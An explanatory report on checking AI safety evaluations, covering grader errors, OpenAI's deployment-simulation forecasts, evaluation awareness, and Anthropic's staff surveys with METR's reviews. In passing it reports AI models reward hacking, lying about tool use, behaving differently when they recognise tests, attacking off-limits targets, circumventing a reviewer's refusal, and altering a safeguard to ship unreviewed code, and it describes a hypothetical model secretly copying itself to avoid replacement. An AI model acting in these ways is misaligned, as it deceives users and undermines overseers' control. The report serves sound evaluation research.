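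Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and graders can agree perfectly on how to apply a bad rule. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve the psychiatrists' differences and worry that it would produce conformity. They recommend asking experts to state their approach in advance and keeping the ratings separate. A release committee could then see how many answers fail by each standard and decide openly which standard to use.

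### Errors by automated graders

Large exercises produce too many answers for people to read, so most use an AI model to grade them. Estimates of how accurate these graders are vary widely. In *ARES* (2026), three security researchers checked 100 graded answers and agreed with 96% of the "unsafe" labels and all of the "safe" ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels on 6,442 samples. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance, and they tended to exaggerate how often attacks succeed. A grader that does well on familiar answers can do badly on the strange ones that attacks produce. When Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used graders on more than five million answers, the success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks.

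The direction of the errors varies. The grader in *SARSteer* (2025) wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed only three of 186 unsafe ones. The grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) wrongly flagged about ten harmless answers and missed 26 violations out of roughly 195.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors:

*measured rate* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

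Here *r* is the true rate of harmful answers, *s* is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of all answers are harmful, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is slightly too low. If only 1% are harmful, the measured rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. The same grader can therefore make a very unsafe model look slightly better than it is and a fairly safe model look much worse.

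Repeated attempts make this worse. If an attacker makes 50 attempts and gets only harmless answers, the same grader has a 92% chance of wrongly counting at least one as a success.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 graded answers by hand for each new attack or defense. This would expose a very bad grader, but it isn't enough to correct the measured rate of harmful answers when that rate is low. Suppose a team wants to measure a rate of 1%. If the grader wrongly flags five of 100 harmless answers, its true error rate on harmless answers could easily be 2% or 10%, and that uncertainty is larger than the 1% the team wants to measure. When harm is rare, people should check every flagged answer, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful answers the grader missed.

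### Comparing findings with problems after release

The obvious way to check a red team is to compare its findings with the problems people report once the model is in use. Very few published studies, if any, do this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* comes closest. It reports that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. This was a new form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. But because the result comes from simulated use, it doesn't show how much a typical red team catches.

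Company statements are at most weak evidence of what red-teaming misses. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and it listed long conversations as an area to improve. Beyer and colleagues had already pointed out that the prompts in common test sets are mostly short, single exchanges. The overlap between the two may be a coincidence, and OpenAI's own testers may have known about the problem before release.

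A developer could do the comparison itself by saving the red team's list on release day and matching it against everything outsiders report in the following year. It would need to account for its own repairs, because if the red team finds 40 problems and the developer fixes 35, outsiders can rediscover only five, and the red team will seem to have missed almost everything. Having a second team test the unrepaired version would avoid this difficulty. The outsiders' reports would still show how many problems remained in the product, a number the red team could have tried to predict.

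### Finding faults and giving reassurance

A developer that announces weeks of expert testing sounds careful whatever the experts found. If it doesn't publish their instructions, the time they had or how they graded answers, readers may be reassured without learning much about the model. The usual reply is that red-teaming is meant to find faults, not to measure how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for exercises meant only to show that a problem exists.

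The reply is convincing for the problems a team does find. The 42 problems in the two-team example are real and worth fixing whether the total is 60 or 100. But the reply doesn't apply when a developer cites a lack of serious findings as a reason to release a model. The developer is then predicting that few serious problems remain, and the reliability of that prediction depends on how good the search was.

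*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how much the quality of the search matters. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It would fail nine times as often on safe models as on unsafe ones, so a failure to break a model is strong evidence of safety. If the team would also break 85% of safe models, it would fail only 1.5 times as often on safe models, and a failure would be much weaker evidence. A high success rate therefore doesn't make a red team's failures informative. The universal jailbreaks AISI found in the best-defended systems are important discoveries, but an attack that works on nearly every model does little to show which one is safer.

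Few developers are likely to know these two percentages for their own red teams. They could estimate the first by giving the team older models with serious problems the team doesn't know about, and the second by giving it models in which much longer searches found nothing serious. A team that missed most of the known problems would have little reason to be confident when it found nothing in a new model.

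## Checking predictions of model behavior against deployment data

A developer with millions of users can check a behavioral evaluation by comparing the predicted rate of bad behavior with the rate after release. OpenAI did this in 2026 for its GPT-5 models, and its study is the fullest direct test so far. The method, deployment simulation, was good at detecting large changes in behavior, but averaged over every behavior OpenAI tracked, it did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

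### How the simulation works

Carroll's team at OpenAI starts from real ChatGPT conversations with a model already in use. It picks a user's message at random, removes everything after it, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if someone spent three messages planning a trip and then asked about visas, the unreleased model gets the conversation up to and including the visa question and writes its own answer.

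An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has tracked before, and the team adds anything important to its list. The team then finalizes the instructions for an AI grader, which labels every reply. If the grader finds hateful content in 12 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. After release, the same grader uses the same instructions to label a sample of the new model's real replies.

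The team tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing facts. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. The team used the first model, GPT-5, as a source of starting conversations and made forecasts for the other three, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

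It compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses prompts that OpenAI chose because they had made earlier models misbehave, which are part of its usual evidence for release decisions. The other assumes that each behavior will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
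|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Large changes and small ones

The difficult prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, so over three releases there were 27 predictions to check of whether a behavior would become more or less common. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in seven. When the team included the deceptive behaviors, which the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the changes that large.

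Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models produced extremist content in response to these prompts, so every comparison was a tie, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of ten predictions and the difficult prompts on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the ties still reveal a weakness, because extremist content became more than five times as common in real use between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the difficult prompts did not detect the increase.

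A release committee can't rely on the figure of 12 in 13, because nobody knows before release which behaviors will change a lot. In the other 14 cases, predictions from the simulation were right eight times and those from the difficult prompts were right nine times, little better than chance. These errors matter less because the real changes were small.

The committee does know when the simulation forecasts a large change. The published figures include 12 forecasts of a change by a factor of roughly 1.5 or more, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of them. That is a good record, but a forecast can get the direction right and the size badly wrong. In one of the ten, unsafe replies about self-harm were forecast to fall by more than 80%, and they fell by about 10%.

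### Why "same as last time" is hard to beat

Before looking at the GPT-5.4 outcomes, the team publicly registered its main hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates. The team scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the result did not support the hypothesis.

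Over the study's 60 forecasts, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. This high correlation is easy to misread because some behaviors are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who knew of a similar gap in its predecessor could have made forecasts that correlated well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about .88 for the simulation and .87 for reusing its predecessor's rates.

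OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 might have a forecast of 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, reusing the old rates gives about the same median error.

The old rates do so well because most behavior carries over from one model to the next. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. Predicting no change is nearly right for those nine, while a simulation adds its own errors. Similarly, in a dry season, predicting the same weather as today is right on most days, so a forecast is useful mainly for the days when the weather changes.

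In eight of the 11 categories where the rate of GPT-5.4's behavior changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only the categories where predicting "no change" was wrong by at least that much. Still, the rate of lying about tools tripled with no sign of this in the old rates, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly.

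A developer that reports close agreement between its forecasts and deployment data has shown very little unless it also reports how accurate a forecast of no change would have been. Without that comparison, its evaluators could become confident in a method that adds nothing to what they already knew.

A forecast can combine the simulation with the old model's real rate. If a simulation's rate is wrong for the old model, it will often be wrong in the same way for the new one, so the simulated change may be more reliable than the simulated rate. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Raising the old real rate of 17.9 by the same proportion gives 31.4, which is closer to the true 39.0 than either the old rate or the simulated one. Across the nine categories with enough data, these combined forecasts are off by a median factor of about 1.2, compared with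 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for the old rates. This method needs testing on another release, because nine categories is a small sample and nobody registered the calculation beforehand.

### Errors toward reassurance

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught the same behavior in GPT-5.1, so a simulation can reveal that a behavior exists and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how common it will be.

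Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which made the model look safer than it was. For example, replies that encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence were three times as common as forecast. A committee told only that the typical error was a factor of 1.5 would probably assume that large errors could be in either direction.

To find out where the errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations and compared them with the original replies. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's working environment, the worst remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used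 to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. The fix is a good reason to expect better forecasts, but only later releases can test whether they improve.

The real rate of a behavior often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts the product after release. Carroll's team had drawn its starting conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have been better.

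Large errors also make a warning easy to dismiss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next model, calls the method "still experimental" and says that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would invent facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected a false alarm caused by the way it removes personal details from conversations. That explanation may be right, but the previous forecast for the same behavior had been far too low, so the method's record gives little guidance about whether to believe its warnings.

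### What the comparison leaves out

Using the same grader before and after release is a sensible way to test the simulation, but it can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 20,000 harmless replies, it would add five per 100,000 to both the forecast and the rate measured after release. GPT-5.4's measured rate of replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs was only 5.2 per 100,000, so nearly all of those flags could be errors and the two figures would still agree. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but this study tests whether the simulation can predict the grader's labels.

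The grader also depends on the model's written reasoning to recognize some kinds of deception. It counts a false statement as an invented fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. A later model that wrote down less of its reasoning would have a lower measured rate of deception both before and after release, even if it deceived users just as often. This is already a concern, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

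The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted its forecasts to the results. But a release committee could have had only the March forecasts, which did not significantly beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts.

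In the first analysis, the April simulation forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts, but Carroll's team then found two mistakes. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that recorded the previous model's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like poor predictors. After the corrections, the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts was barely significant, and the team says this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

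The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that outside developers build on the models. Someone planning to misuse ChatGPT might well choose a temporary chat. Because the same filters applied before and after release, the forecasts could be accurate for the conversations the team included and wrong for those it left out.

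Each simulation also stops after one reply, although OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are weaker in long conversations. Early experiments with several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI also judged its own predictions, since it chose the categories, wrote the grader's instructions and holds the conversations that could prove it wrong. It published a failed hypothesis, a 21-fold error and a correction that weakened its case, which makes it less likely that it deliberately flattered its results. But publishing these doesn't protect against blind spots that the whole team shares.

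### Can models tell that they are being tested?

One reason to start from real conversations is that models can often recognize a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Carroll's team measured this by showing records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It usually recognized the tests by their format, such as a question that read like an exam or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

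These figures show that a model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it thinks about this while working, let alone behaves differently as a result. Students know when they are taking a math exam, and the grade is still informative because knowing doesn't help them solve the problems. Tests of a model's ability are similar unless the model deliberately underperforms. Awareness is a bigger problem in tests of honesty or restraint, because a model that recognizes the test could behave well just until it is over.

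GPT-5.2's written reasoning is better evidence, because nobody had asked it about tests. In two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, it reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about grading or oversight in 62% and 76% of the test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. AI monitors judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations. But monitors can only infer this from what the model wrote, and a model may notice a test without writing about it.

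To show that a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, researchers would have to give it the same task with and without that belief. The Astra system card has a weaker check. In simulated coding work, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

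A model's awareness that it is being tested can also cause false alarms. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that it sometimes attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the danger.

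Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo also had only three days for testing. Because of these weaknesses in its test, it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

### Describing a situation and acting in it

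Many behavioral evaluations describe a situation and ask what the model would do, or which of several actions is right, instead of putting the model in that situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent the behavior of an agent, a model connected to software that lets it take actions.

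They imagine a model that works inside an AI company and is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would explain this, point out that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A model working as an agent might instead learn this from a cheerful email about an upgrade, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice or ask it to make one.

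Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between the two cases:

- An agent has to pick out the important facts from a mass of information, while a questionnaire states them and often makes the moral issue obvious.
- An agent builds its actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless, while a model answering a questionnaire usually picks from a short list.
- An agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts over a long period.
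- The software around an agent gives it a memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how the model works through a problem.

They cite evidence that these differences matter. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. In one experiment, a simple planning aid raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. In other experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. Standard safety training also made one misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

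This is a strong case against treating the answers as a measurement of how an agent will behave, but the answers could still help predict it. Psychologists can use a personality questionnaire to predict who will be outgoing at a party, even though filling it in is nothing like going to one, if they have shown that the answers correlate with the behavior. Researchers could test for a similar correlation by giving a range of models both the questionnaire and realistic agent tasks, then checking whether the models with the worst answers also behave worst. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the existing evidence preliminary and the question open.

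Deployment simulation avoids much of the problem because the model responds to a real request without anyone describing a dilemma to it. Simulation is harder with agents. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict, so OpenAI has a second model make up the responses of the agent's tools. These responses were unconvincing at first. An AI judge shown a real run and a simulated one mixed them up only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

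The simulation was somewhat less convincing for Astra, with a different judge making this mistake 42.6% of the time. Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original tasks, which several earlier models had done. OpenAI found nearly equal rates of reasoning about grading and oversight in simulated and real coding work. Even so, simulated coding may not look as real to a model as simulated ChatGPT conversations, which closely matched real ones.

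The Astra results show how much the choice of test can matter. In one purpose-built test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target that was off limits. Sol attacked the target in 55% of runs. In another such test, an automated reviewer refused to let the model run a command, and Sol tried to get around the refusal 5% of the time. Astra never did either. A committee that saw only these results might think OpenAI had solved the problem.

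The simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI staff suggests that serious misbehavior had roughly halved. A monitor flagged it in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, a user asked for an emergency change, and Astra altered a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code. OpenAI warns that a score of zero on the planted target doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit. Comparing the simulation and planted-target results with the rate of serious misbehavior in Astra's later real work would show which predicted that rate better.

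### What outsiders can check

Governments and independent researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can run a version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Carroll's team had newer OpenAI models write new final replies to 100,000 of them. The rates predicted from these replies differed from the real rates after release by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used OpenAI's recent private data. When comparing two models, predictions based on WildChat were right about which would behave better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

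In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and called the predictions "surprisingly accurate". That is fair given how old the conversations are, but the errors can still be large. For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. If a forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this precise can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they can rarely show whether a model has become safer.

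Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the other behaviors. Most WildChat conversations are short and use no tools, so this is as one would expect from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for deception and similar behaviors only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though forecasts of whether a model would conceal its uncertainty became about three times worse.

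Public conversations let researchers compare models from different developers, who can't share their users' private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, a tool made by Anthropic that generates artificial conversations to search for serious misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order in both.

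Such close agreement is odd, because Petri tests for dangerous behavior under pressure, while 3% of the WildChat samples are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something general about a model's safety, or that common minor faults may largely determine Petri's overall scores. Newer models may also tend to do better on both tests, which would explain part of the agreement. Agreement between two tests can't show that either one predicts how the other developers' models behave with real users.

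Independent researchers could learn more from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four outside groups that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and investigate how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior. If assessors like these could also grade a random sample of real replies by hand, they could test the AI grader, whose accuracy OpenAI had to assume in its own comparison.

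## Checking verdicts that rest on staff surveys and expert opinion

Many capability evaluations are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than confirming it. A developer picks a task that any model with the ability ought to manage. If a model fails despite good elicitation, it probably lacks the ability, but a model that passes may still lack other skills the ability requires. Once models pass every such test, the developer needs another way to decide whether they are dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached that point in early 2026 and asked its staff for their judgment.

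### How Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of tests

At the time, Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The worry was that such models would speed up AI research itself, with unpredictable results. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic gives its scores on tests meant to show that a model falls short of this threshold. These are some of them, next to the limits that Anthropic had set:

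| Test | Limit | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up performance-critical code | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 times with experimental software |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, harder cases | 90% | 66% |

Anthropic had planned to rule out that a model had reached the threshold if it scored below 0.6 on the research projects, and to look more closely if it scored higher. Opus 4.6 and the model before it both scored barely above 0.6. Since Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests, Anthropic concluded that the tests were no longer useful for ruling out the threshold.

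Even the tests depended partly on opinion, because the designer of the research-project test chose its limit of 0.6 by judgment. But a limit chosen beforehand at least commits the developer to a standard, and the survey that replaced the tests had no such limit.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to Opus 4.6's scaffolding (the tools and software around the model) had a more than 50% chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

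Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several of them had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with these, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as zero out of 16.

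Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold, though it expected such a model to get many from most parts of the company. It had deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people without much experience of a model can't have a well-informed opinion of it.

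In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The report's summary of the survey left out the original split of 11, three and two, which appeared only in the system card.

In the system card, Anthropic said that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model and that models would probably cross it soon. Anthropic also prepared the additional safety report that crossing the threshold would have required, and it already had the necessary security measures in place. A wrong verdict would therefore have changed little in practice. The same method would be much riskier if a release depended on the verdict.

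### What METR objected to

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent about seven weeks reviewing the automated-research part of the risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought replacement almost impossible and someone who gave it a 45% chance would have ticked the same box. Even if everyone ticked it, their average estimate could be anywhere from 0% to just under 50%.

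The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had made the same complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6* when the system card appeared. He argued that a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold is enough to require the safeguards, because the aim was to rule the threshold out. Whether 10% is enough depends on how burdensome the safeguards are, but a survey can't help with that decision if it can't distinguish 10% from 1%.

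METR thought the survey's wording might also have nudged people toward reassuring answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording, the small sample and the follow-up conversations minor problems. It had seen only summaries of those conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

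Even without any pressure, following up with only one side biases the result. Suppose each of the 16 people had a 20% chance of misreading the question, whatever they answered, and everyone who misread it would switch sides once someone explained it. Correcting only the five positive answers would reduce them to four on average. Correcting all 16 would also turn about two of the 11 negative answers positive, for a total of about six, so the one-sided correction would lower a count that was already too low.

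METR had two broader objections and rated both as significant. First, Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for other kinds of research, such as weapons development, without explicitly arguing for this. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence. Second, Anthropic had considered only full automation, but progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while humans only chose the direction.

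#### The missing answer

METR (2026) raised another significant objection in the original version of its review, which it later updated. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised risk report and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, which the published summary had left out. The updated review therefore drops both objections. The corrections make the summary more accurate but don't fix the more serious problems, because correcting a summary can't supply percentages that people were never asked to give.

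### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original risk report.

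METR had reached similar conclusions in October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through deliberate sabotage. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write out simple thoughts about bad goals or about being tested, and that some conclusions about how likely the model was to misbehave "may be overconfident". But it agreed that the risk was low. The review also improved the report. METR's list of significant problems shrank from six to three between drafts, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

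In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and again agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

Anthropic could not have used that evidence when it decided to release the model. A developer that relies on it learns whether a model is safe only after releasing it. That may be acceptable when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, but it is more dangerous after a large jump in capability. In either case, a few weeks without incidents are little evidence about rare harms.

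The reviews suggest that Anthropic's conclusions were reasonable but its stated grounds for them were too weak. They can't show that the conclusions were correct, because METR's agreement is also expert opinion. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the automated-research review, although it made no redactions. METR is right to want such vetoes ended, because outsiders can't learn much from a series of favorable reviews if the developer could have blocked an unfavorable one.

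### The verdicts that followed

For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but wrote that it suspected doing so would have lowered the numbers.

The two surveys are a small test of whether this kind of question can detect progress. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people (31%) gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6. At most five of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considered the new model's improvement larger than the previous trend. If the survey could detect gains in ability, the share of worrying answers should probably have risen. But samples this small could easily miss a real increase, and the two surveys may have reached different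 people. Staff may also expect more of an entry-level researcher as models improve.

By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold to cover models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress. The survey was still about entry-level staff, so it no longer measured the threshold directly. Mythos Preview had also passed nearly all the automated tests, and Anthropic did not use them for the decision. Anthropic described the verdict that the model fell short of the threshold as "a qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer", the person in charge of applying its safety policy. The officer based the judgment on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic called the judgment informed but acknowledged that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders.

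Anthropic had a new test by its August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The test measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use scored 62.8%. The 85% figure is still an opinion, but Anthropic stated it before any of its models reached it.

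Elsewhere, the same report relied on very few opinions. Its only evidence about robotics research was apparently one interviewee's estimate that AI had sped it up by 10%.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company retroactively changed one of its February ratings in the same way. The two labels have no strict definition, so nobody can tell how large either change was. If "very low" had meant, say, less than 1%, a later reader could at least have asked whether the February estimate was too low by a factor of two or 20.

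#### Biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path to a new weapon.

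Verdicts on the higher threshold depend heavily on people's judgment. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the verdict rested mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and found its strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance lacking.

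Automated tests can't easily replace these human judgments. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos Preview had already done better on average than three-quarters of the human specialists who took it. Anthropic considers that skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new weapons.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR had another significant objection to the Opus 4.6 survey. Its own experiments had made it skeptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

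In the best known of these, from early 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding no longer applies, because those tools are long out of date. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. They were probably also too low, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. That doesn't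 show that developers have become better at estimating the effect.

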